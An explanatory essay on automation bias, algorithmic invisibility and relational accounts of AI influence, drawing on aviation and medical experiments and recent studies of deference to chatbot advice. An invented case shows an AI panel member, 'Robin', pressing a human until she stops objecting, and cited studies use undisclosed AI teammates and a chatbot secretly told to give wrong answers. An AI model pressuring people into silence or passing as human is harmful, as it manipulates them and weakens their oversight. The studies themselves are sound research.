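# Automation bias, algorithmic invisibility and relational accounts of AI influence

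## Three explanations of how AI sways people

People who work with AI systems sometimes follow advice they could have checked, sometimes do not notice that an algorithm has arranged what they see, and sometimes treat one another differently because an AI has joined the conversation. Three families of explanation address these behaviors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information, which leads to errors when the aid is wrong or fails to flag a problem. Algorithmic invisibility here means that people do not perceive that an algorithm or AI system is shaping what they see or do. A relational account traces the influence to how the system takes part in a relationship or group, and not only to one person's perception or decision.

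### A hiring panel

In an invented case, a hospital needs a ward manager and has sixty applications. Software scores them and passes the top ten, in order, to a panel of three: Marta, the chair; Daniel; and Ines, who joined the hospital last year. They discuss the ten candidates in an online thread, where an AI participant with the display name Robin summarises CVs and replies to their posts.

The software has ranked second an applicant who lacks the nursing registration the job requires. Daniel has the applicant's CV open, and the gap is plain on the first page. He votes to interview anyway because the software rated the applicant so highly. Automation bias describes this moment, when Daniel follows a wrong recommendation despite having the evidence against it.

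In a second version of the case, the personnel office forwards the list without mentioning the software, and the panel assumes that a colleague put the names in that order, or that the order means nothing. Daniel still reads the top few more carefully and more kindly than the rest. It would be odd to say that he trusts machines too much, since he doesn't know one was involved. Algorithmic invisibility refers to the panel's failure to perceive that software had ordered the list.

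Meanwhile, Ines posts her doubts about the second applicant. Robin briskly challenges each one, asking whether she is sure, whether she has weighed it against the applicant's experience, and what she would propose instead. Nothing Robin posts is false. After the third reply Ines stops posting, and Marta and Daniel take her silence for agreement. A relational account starts from exchanges like this one. Nobody has accepted a recommendation from Robin, but the panel has lost an objection it needed because of how its human and software members dealt with each other.

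The changed detail about the list also separates automation bias from algorithmic invisibility. Automation bias, as researchers usually describe it, requires that Daniel know he has an automated aid, while invisibility requires that he not know, so the two can hardly both explain how he handled the same ranking at the same moment. A relational account can apply in either case, since Robin's manner might silence Ines whether or not she knows that Robin is software. Experiments could test whether knowing would help her.

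### Where the contrast comes from

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed undisclosed AI teammates in small online groups. They used "social blindspot" to mean the influence of teammates whom people did not recognise as AI. In a single sentence, they explicitly distinguished this from algorithmic invisibility and automation bias, saying that those stress "perceptual or decision-level oversight rather than relational dynamics".

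The word "oversight" is ambiguous in that sentence. In most writing about AI it means supervision. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) uses it that way when it mentions the fear of losing human oversight over intelligent machines. So does *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026), which discusses automation bias and human oversight together and warns that a person formally in charge can end up rubber-stamping what the machine proposes. Yan and colleagues must mean a failure to notice, because "perceptual supervision" makes little sense and a perceptual lapse is what happens when nobody sees that software ranked the list. The hiring panel involves both kinds of oversight. It exists to supervise the software, and Daniel overlooks the missing registration while supervising. From here on, "human oversight" means supervision, and the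 lapse is called "overlooking".

Yan and colleagues cite three works for the contrast, but none is a source for the definitions. Rahwan and colleagues use neither term; they propose a science that would observe AI systems in their surroundings, much as ethologists observe animals. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) doesn't use the terms either, and is about how AI systems can explain their behaviour to the people who use them. *Atlas of AI* (2021), in which Crawford sets out to expose the mining, labour and data collection behind AI, has no index entry for either term.

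Two of these works lean towards the relational side. Rahwan and colleagues write that machines "form relationships with us that can alter our social systems". Ehsan and Riedl complain that researchers who study explanation keep picturing one person in front of one machine. They describe an engineer who must choose the size of his company's cloud servers on an AI system's recommendation, and who will answer to several other teams if the choice is bad. They suggest that a technical explanation may not be enough for him, and that he may also need to see what his colleagues make of the recommendation. Their argument is about relationships at work, which makes their paper a poor citation for views that supposedly leave relationships out.

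Read charitably, all three works deal with something hidden, but what is hidden differs. Rahwan and colleagues worry about systems whose inner workings are hard to interpret or are trade secrets, and Crawford worries about material costs that users never see. Neither problem is the same as failing to notice that an algorithm is there. If Daniel knew that software had ranked the applicants but had no idea how, the system would be opaque to him but not invisible.

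Yan and colleagues draw this contrast themselves. The works they cite do not establish it, so it has to be judged on its merits, though it could still be a good one. It can be tested against a definition of automation bias from a research tradition that began with aviation. "Algorithmic invisibility" is a looser label, which is why the meaning given at the start is a stipulation.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) provides some independent support for the idea that the accounts cover different things. It sorts the fields that study people and AI by their unit of analysis: the individual for human–computer interaction and social psychology, groups and society for sociology. The division is not strict, because the paper also uses social psychology, an "individual" field, to explain why people respond to machines socially at all. Research that starts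 at the decision level can also go beyond it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) extends the study of overreliance to emotional support, companionship and the spread of shared norms.

### Four outcomes of advice

Comparing the accounts requires a way to record the effect of advice. The simplest is to classify each case by whether the advice was right and whether the person accepted it.

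| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Daniel's vote for the unregistered applicant is overreliance. If he had rejected a sound recommendation because he dislikes software, that would have been under-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. Daniel may therefore distrust the ranking and still follow it because he has a ward to run and only forty minutes for the whole list.

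The table records results but not how people reached them. Suppose the software's top applicant is excellent and Daniel approves her without opening her CV. His decision belongs in the cell for correct reliance, even though the same habit will lead him to make a mistake on the next applicant. Automation bias concerns that habit, so a count of bad outcomes can miss much of it when the software is usually right.

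It also helps to know what the person would have done alone. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. They counted the cases in which an expert had been right alone but then adopted wrong advice, and found a rate of about 7%. This measure is stricter than the overreliance cell, which also includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Overall, the AI system improved the experts' performance.

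Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect where no clear standard of correctness exists. Tumour cells can be counted, but most hiring questions have no comparably definite answer. The invented panel can check whether applicants meet the registration requirement, but it has no clear standard for judging whether the third applicant would make a better manager than the fourth.

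### Weight of advice

When the judgement is a number, researchers can also measure how far a person moves. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Daniel scores an applicant at 60 out of 100, then sees that the software's score is 80 and changes his to 75. He has moved 15 of the 20 points between his first score and the software's, so the weight is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of zero would mean that he ignored the advice, and a weight of one would mean that he adopted it fully. If he had dropped to 55, the weight would be −0.25 because he moved away from the advice.

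*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives a way to interpret this weight. If a person averages two estimates according to how precise each one seems, a weight w on the advice implies that it seemed w/(1 − w) times as precise as the person's own first estimate. Daniel's weight of 0.75 gives 0.75/0.25 = 3, so he acts as if the software were three times as precise as he is. A weight of 0.5 would mean he treated the two as equally precise. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier findings that people move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, although going halfway would generally be reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant.

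The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. For example, someone who starts at 79, is advised 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 3. Many researchers cut such values back to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide overreaction. The average also depends on which participants are included. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension portfolios, the mean weight was 0.51 among participants who changed their portfolio and 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included as zeros. A different calculation on the same experiment, which compares groups that received different recommendations, gives 0.368. Before comparing a claim that people give AI advice "40% weight" with another study's figure, readers therefore need to know how each figure was calculated and which participants it included.

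A high weight isn't an error in itself, since moving 0.75 of the way towards a good score is sensible. The formula also requires both an estimate and a piece of advice. Robin never gave Ines a number, so the formula can't be applied when she goes quiet.

### Informational and normative influence

Daniel's 0.75 could have another explanation. He may not think the software is precise at all, but stay close to the software's score to avoid writing the justification that the personnel office asks for whenever a panellist departs from it by more than a few points.

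The social psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named this difference in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is accepting what others convey as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect. Their participants judged the lengths of lines after learning of other people's wrong answers. Those who answered anonymously from behind partitions went along with the group less than those who sat face to face with it, but they still did so sometimes. They seem to have felt much less pressure to fit in but still suspected that the others might be right.

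The same test would work on the panel if Ines voted by secret ballot. A vote against the second applicant would mean that Robin had silenced her without convincing her. If she voted in favour, Robin may have changed her mind.

As a first approximation, automation bias explains informational influence and the relational accounts explain normative influence, but there are exceptions to both. A ranking can exert normative influence when an organisation's rules back it, and Yasseri and colleagues describe machine outputs gaining authority through such rules and through delegation. A brisk tone can also convey information, since Ines may infer from Robin's confidence that she has missed something in the file.

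Yasseri and colleagues review decades of experiments in which people knowingly applied norms of politeness and reciprocity to computers. An AI participant may therefore exert some normative pressure of its own, even when people know it is an AI. They add that people can expect cooperation from an artificial partner while feeling less bound to return it. But even if Ines doesn't care what Robin thinks of her, she may feel pressure because Marta and Daniel are reading the thread while Robin criticises her argument. That pressure would come from the two humans, and the AI would only trigger it.

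### Three kinds of awareness

The question "Did she know it was an AI?" conflates three kinds of awareness. Awareness of presence is knowing that an AI system is involved. Awareness of identity is knowing which participant is the AI. Awareness of effect is knowing that the system has changed one's judgement or conduct.

A notice at the top of the thread, "AI tools may take part in this discussion", would give the panel awareness of presence, but they wouldn't know whether the AI was Robin or someone else they had never met. A label beside Robin's name would identify Robin as the AI. Even with both, Ines might not realise that she stopped objecting because of Robin's tone, and might sincerely say that she had run out of points to make. A person can also have awareness of effect without the other two kinds. Ines could notice that Robin puts her off speaking but think Robin is an unpleasant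 man in the finance department.

These distinctions affect how to interpret the social blindspot. Yan and colleagues did not tell participants that AI might be present, and afterwards asked them to mark each teammate as human, AI or "not sure". That question measures whether participants could identify the AI, not whether they had noticed a teammate making them more guarded. Yan and colleagues do give a reason to think people would be poor at noticing this. In older research on the "bias blindspot", people recognised biases in others more readily than in themselves. If that carries over to AI, Marta would be more likely than Ines to notice Robin's effect on Ines, provided Marta was watching for it.

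## Automation bias: deference as an error in a decision

Research on automation bias began with airline pilots. By the 1990s, cockpit computers navigated, worked out fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed faults, while crews increasingly monitored them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had pointed out the problem with this arrangement in 1983. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) summarises her argument that designers installed automatic control because it was more reliable than the human operator, and then asked the operator to make sure it worked.

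The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with several colleagues, studied what people do when the computer is wrong. In a simulation that Mosier's team published in 1992, an engine caught fire and an automated checklist called for shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) recount this result and add that a quarter of pilots made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Engine fires are evidently confusing even without automation, so the automated checklist can account only for the difference between the two error rates.

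*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, defines automation bias as the omission and commission errors that people make by using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Researchers still use this definition.

A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice even though other information contradicts it, as the pilots did when they shut down the healthy engine. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose aircraft drifts from its planned altitude on autopilot. No alert sounds and he doesn't notice, although the altimeter no longer agrees with the flight plan. On the hospital's hiring panel, Daniel's vote for the unregistered applicant was a commission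 error. He would have made an omission error if the software normally flagged expired registrations but had missed one, and he hadn't checked the date because nothing was flagged.

In both cases the person could have caught the automation's error. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing in the cockpit contradicts it is misinformed rather than biased.

### The 1999 experiment

People also miss problems without automation, so a count of missed problems cannot show that automation caused them. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on the same simulated flight task. Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

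Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their own aircraft, which demanded most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and recommended a response.

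The aid failed to announce six events, and on six other occasions its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told the students using the aid that it could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew to trust the instruments.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
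| Wrong recommendations followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid responded to 97% of the six unannounced events, and students with it to 59%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one resisted every one. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students' response rate for unannounced events as 65%, which does not match her own average and may be the figure for wrong recommendations repeated by mistake.)

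Students with the aid did better across all 100 events because it helped them with the ordinary ones, although students without it did better on the events it handled badly. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap on those events as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. Skitka and colleagues' own summary, that people without the aid outperformed people with it, is true only of those events.

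Skitka's averages can be used to estimate roughly how often such an aid can fail before it does more harm than good. On an ordinary event, the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points. On the twelve events it handled badly, subtracting the third row of the table from the fourth gives 5.64 correct responses with the aid and 11.83 without it, a loss of about 52 points per event. If p is the share of events that the aid handles badly, gains and losses balance when 13 × (1 − p) = 52 × p, which makes p about 0.2. An aid that failed on fewer than one event in five would therefore still help overall. The estimate assumes that students would treat a worse aid in the same way, which is doubtful. It also assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is plainly false in a cockpit, where hundreds of punctual button presses don't make up for shutting down the wrong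 engine.

### Why people stop checking

In the simulator, students had to look away from the joystick task every time they checked the gauges, whereas the aid's messages gave them instructions. Mosier and Skitka's explanation draws on the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, the idea that people spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. On this view, people are tempted to follow a recommendation that is usually right instead of checking for themselves because it is easier, even if they don't believe that the computer knows best.

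The shortcut then changes where the students look. If they expect a message when a gauge is in the red, they have less reason to check the gauges, and nothing prompts them to check when the message fails to come. Any attention this saved did not make their tracking in the joystick task significantly better than that of the unaided students, and the two groups rated the session as equally hard and reported equal effort. Either the aid saved them little attention or they used it on something the experiment did not measure.

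People may also treat the aid as a colleague who is handling the task. People often try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. When she asked the aided students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility", those who agreed more strongly had made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been describing a habit they had noticed in themselves, whatever its cause.

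In another experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students who flew alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, which may have made them less helpful, although real co-pilots have other work too. Holding people accountable seems to help more than adding a second person. In a later study by Skitka's team, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or for overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for the joystick task.

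The remaining explanation is that people come to trust an aid that keeps being right and so check it less, which researchers have called "learned carelessness". The 1999 results fit this explanation less well than one might expect. The aid announced 94% of events and gave correct directives 94% of the time, but the students estimated these figures at about 81% and 82%. They also remembered that the gauges were always accurate. On average, they underrated the aid and knew of a better source, yet still made about four errors out of a possible six by relying on it. Trust did make some difference within the group, since students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors. (The correlations are negative, although Skitka's summary describes them the other way round.) But it is hard to explain the errors as a result of overrating the aid.

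### Complacency and attention

Aviation researchers had an older word, complacency, for poor monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. In experiments, it usually means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine does a task than when they do it by hand. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them several minutes ahead of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed, considerably fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they worked without it.

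Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both literatures and proposed that the two overlap and are linked by attention. In their account, a person with too many tasks to attend to focuses on those that need doing by hand. As long as the aid works, nothing goes wrong, and the person learns that checking was unnecessary. The habit of not checking may therefore be well established by the time the aid fails. A silent failure then leads to an omission error, while a wrong directive may lead to a commission error.

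This explains why complacency drops sharply when an aid's reliability varies over time, because people don't see the aid succeed for long enough that they stop checking it. It also explains why expertise is a poor defence, since experts have had more years in which the machine was right. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

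Competition between tasks cannot fully explain automation bias, however. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found the bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart tracing. A defender of the attentional account can reply that trust alone may reduce checking, but then trust explains the bias and competing tasks only make it worse.

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt's 2012 systematic review looked beyond aviation, particularly at medicine, and found automation bias in many fields. It also found that wrong advice from clinical software could make users abandon correct decisions. People relied on the software more when they trusted it or when their time or mental capacity was under pressure, and less when they were confident in their own judgement. The evidence on design was less settled. One study found that people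 were more likely to follow prominently displayed advice, whether or not it was correct, but another found little sign that prominence mattered.

The review also reported complaints that the term was ill defined, and its results from aviation show why that is a problem. In two studies, people made more commission errors than omission errors. In another, the omission rate was 55% and nobody made a commission error. A single underlying tendency could produce such different patterns if the tasks differed enough, but the two errors may also have different causes.

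### Failures to see and failures to weigh

Yan and colleagues described automation bias and algorithmic invisibility together as "perceptual or decision-level" overlooking. Omission errors make it hard to treat invisibility as the perceptual problem and automation bias as the decision-level one, because the pilot who never notices the altitude drift makes no decision about it.

In the 1999 experiment, the experimenters recorded an omission error only if a student did not respond to an event at all, so pressing the wrong button counted as noticing. The figure of 2.44 missed events therefore mostly measures failures to notice, although a student could have seen a gauge in the red and chosen to do nothing.

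Commission errors may also involve perception. Parasuraman and Manzey describe several ways in which someone can end up following a wrong directive. He may not look at the other instruments, he may look at them without taking in what they show, or he may take in the contrary reading and discount it. Only the last is clearly a matter of how he weighs evidence, and they thought there was little evidence on how often it happens.

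Skitka's experiment with pairs gives another reason to separate omission and commission errors. Some of the students learned during training that people tend to make both errors with automated aids, and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 wrong recommendations out of six, against 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. One plausible reason is that a wrong recommendation still gives the person a cue to stop and check, whereas an event the aid doesn't announce gives no cue. Neither telling students that they must verify every recommendation nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen significantly reduced either type of error.

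Automation bias remains distinct from algorithmic invisibility, because the students knew they had an aid even though they failed to see a gauge. But "decision-level" describes only some commission errors, and a remedy aimed at better decisions will leave much of automation bias unaddressed.

### Shortcut or overtrust

The definition by Mosier and colleagues is about people who do not look carefully. It fits Daniel badly, because he had the applicant's CV open and saw that the registration was missing. For such cases, Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, a person follows an aid's output, or the absence of one, without consulting contrary evidence that was within reach. In strong automation bias, the person does so even after attending to that evidence.

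They match these to two explanations in the experimental literature. Mosier and Skitka's cognitive-heuristic account holds that people use the aid to save effort. The overtrust account holds that people trust the system more than its abilities warrant. Parasuraman and Manzey fall under this second account because they trace both complacency and automation bias to such trust. Only overtrust readily explains strong automation bias, since someone who has already examined the contrary evidence saves little effort by ignoring it.

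Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found evidence of overtrust in experiments published in 2002. Most participants expected an automated aid to far outperform a human helper. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even after learning that it made twice as many errors as they did.

The two accounts may apply to different situations. Skitka's team found that believing computers are superior was only weakly related to commission errors when people had to look for the contrary evidence. In their earlier work, where all the relevant data were easy to see, the same belief strongly predicted compliance. Differences in effort and vigilance determine who checks when checking is laborious, but they matter less when the evidence is easy to see, and beliefs about the machine then matter more.

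A sceptic can doubt that strong automation bias exists, because someone who is unsure of her own judgement and knows that the system has a good record may be right to defer. Suppose a pathologist answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, the software is correct 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The software is right and she is wrong in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3), and the reverse is true in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). When they disagree, the software is therefore right about 79% of the time (27/34). If she has nothing else to go on, she should defer whenever they disagree, even though she will give up a correct answer in 7% of all cases.

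Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts gave up correct estimates at about that rate, and Jovchevski and colleagues offer this as an example of strong automation bias. The rate alone cannot show that the experts were biased. A better clue is that they adopted the software's contrary advice 67 times, and it hurt in 38 cases and helped in only 29. Sensible deference should help more often than it hurts, unless the software was less accurate than the experts had reason to think.

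Jovchevski and colleagues reply to the sceptic that how well trust is calibrated depends on what the system can actually do, not on how confident the user is. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't sure. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data included too few people with irregular earnings like this applicant's, but he defers to it because it has generally served him well. They argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased.

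The example is convincing, but it shouldn't depend on how the decision turns out. Good policies sometimes give bad results, as the pathologist's does. The officer's deference is unreasonable because of something he knew beforehand. If the system is right 90% of the time in general but only 60% of the time for applicants like this one, and the officer is right 70% of the time, then the system is right in only 18 of every 46 disagreements about such applicants. He should rely on his own judgement in these cases, though he should defer to the system in others. The concept of strong automation bias is easiest to defend if it means failing to use that kind of specific knowledge.

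### Why the deference might be wrong

Jovchevski and colleagues consider weak automation bias a form of negligence that can be culpable in high-stakes work. They think strong automation bias raises further moral problems, even when the person has been diligent.

One argument from Jovchevski and colleagues concerns autonomy, the capacity to act on beliefs and values that are one's own. In their example, a radiologist's software classifies a lung nodule as benign, but she sees that it has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked for years, both established warning signs. If she concludes that the nodule is probably not benign and discharges the patient anyway, she acts against her own judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument works only if she is fairly sure of herself. If she is unsure and trusts the software more than her own judgement, deferring may follow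 from what she believes. Even then, they argue, her trust should respond to evidence. One mistake by the software need not reduce her trust, but if she keeps abandoning correct judgements for wrong outputs and trusts it just as much afterwards, she has stopped revising her beliefs in the way autonomy requires.

Another version of the argument concerns the radiologist's workplace. An organisation may demand a long justification from anyone who departs from the system's recommendation, and people who always consult the system lose practice at judging for themselves. In time they may stop believing they have the authority to disagree. Jovchevski and colleagues call autonomy in this sense "a relational phenomenon", so their account extends well beyond an individual's decision.

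It is also hard to reconcile with something they say earlier. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools were especially reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so lowered their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues say that this kind of deference comes from institutional incentives and isn't automation bias. By that standard, Daniel is not biased if he stays close to the software's score merely to avoid writing a justification. Yet in their second argument, they treat the same demand for justifications as a cause of strong automation bias. The two passages are compatible if the incentives only cause bias once people come to believe in the system's authority, but in a real hospital it would be hard to tell when that had happened.

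Their last argument is about what people in high-stakes work owe to those they affect. A human reviewer is there to consider the reasons in the particular case. If the radiologist explains that she followed the software against the evidence because it is usually right, her reason for trusting it isn't specific to this patient. Jovchevski and colleagues even suggest that an error she makes in this way is more troubling than the same error by a system authorized to decide alone.

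Many patients would disagree, at least where the software is much better than the doctor. Jovchevski and colleagues allow for this by accepting deference when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot check. Their argument is strongest when the reviewer has evidence about the case that the system has missed or misread. For these situations, they recommend tools that make users stop and reflect or warn them that an output may be unreliable.

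### The objection that complacency is only a label

When an investigator writes that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, it can be hard to tell what "complacent" adds to the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into measurable parts, that no observation could prove them false, and that people soon apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

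SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an aviation-safety reference page, illustrates the first charge. It lists terms that writers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a low index of suspicion, none of which describes a mechanism. The second charge is circular reasoning. If the only sign that the crew were complacent is that they missed the warning, complacency cannot also explain why they missed it.

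The third charge also applies in part to automation bias. Mosier and colleagues tied the term to a particular cause, the use of automated cues in place of vigilance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more broadly as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and so does *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies. These definitions don't specify a cause, so the term is easy to apply to new systems, but in this broader sense it can't explain why people over-rely on them.

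Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel by defending three related concepts (trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness), though they did not defend complacency by name. They argued that researchers can measure each of the three separately from performance, through behaviour, physiological signs and self-reports.

The same answer works for complacency if researchers measure attention separately from its results. Lyell and colleagues did something close to this in 2017 with 120 final-year medical students, who prescribed drugs in a simulated electronic system. In simple cases, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no software support. The students also consulted less of the information that could have verified the advice, and the researchers cited this as one reason for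 the commission errors. Because checking was measured separately from prescribing errors, the explanation could have been shown to be false if students had checked just as much and still made the errors.

Calling someone complacent implies that they checked too little, but SKYbrary points out that nobody can easily define how often they should have checked. A comparison group helps only partly. The unaided students in 1999 caught nearly all of the six events, but a person with a reliable aid and other work to do ought to look at the gauges less often than a person without one. Measures of attention can show that people check less when they have an aid, but showing that they check too little also requires knowing how often the aid fails, how serious a missed failure would be, and what else needed their attention at the time. An investigator who already knows about the crash can easily forget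 those other demands on their attention.

Dekker and Hollnagel proposed studying the characteristics of human performance and saying less about states of mind that nobody can observe. Much of the research on automation bias meets that standard, because it compares how aided and unaided people perform on the same events. The claim that people use the aid as a shortcut also needs the evidence about checking. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, later contrasted models that judge an individual's thinking against a norm with models in which people and machines make sense of a situation together.

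The choice between these models affects who gets the blame. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Before the first accident, in October 2018, Boeing had not told pilots or airlines that the software existed, and it had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no new training. Calling the first crew complacent would make no sense, because nobody had told them to watch the software.

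## How far people defer to current AI systems, and when they resist

The aids in the flight simulators did one narrow job, and the experimenters knew exactly how often the aids were right. A chatbot answers almost any question in fluent prose, and its users rarely know how often it is right on a given kind of question. Researchers have recently tested how people treat these answers, in several cases by deliberately making them wrong.

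### Fewer people admit that they don't know

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong.

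In the first experiment, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with wrong answers the model had generated earlier. In the repeat, participants without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%.

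In the other three experiments, half the participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the advice also appeared on the screen whether or not participants wanted it.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, advice on request (843 people) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
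| Correct, advice on request | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Declined, advice shown automatically (853 people) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Correct, advice shown automatically | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Unrequested advice worked about as well as requested advice, so the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask.

Another of the paid experiments, with 812 people, measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people who had no AI and 75.9 for people who did, about two and a half times as high. With payment it was 37.7 and 73.5. (The paper's abstract says that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits only the paid groups.)

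Payment made people more careful. When they had to request the advice and saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question, they asked for it on 4.53 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.27 when nothing was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people declined to answer, but found no sign of this. Payment raised the rate of declining by roughly similar amounts with and without AI, and the rate remained very low with AI.

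This habit cost participants money. Under the payment rule, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment with advice on request, paid participants with AI were right on 16% of the questions and wrong on about 76%, which works out to a loss of six cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

Whether it is sensible to delegate to a tool depends on what a person has reason to believe about it. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the advice was nearly always wrong. Nobody told the participants that the tool was failing. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone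 used to models like these might reasonably have expected good answers here too. A person who has just received an answer from a source she trusts also has less reason to say "I don't know".

The drop in accuracy is more worrying than the drop in "I don't know" answers. Across the unpaid groups, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly and people with it 9.2%, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. But these experiments cannot show how people behave when the advice is usually good. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as far in that case.

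### Cognitive surrender

An experiment can get closer to this question by mixing good and bad advice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten.

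Some participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half the puzzles. Participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

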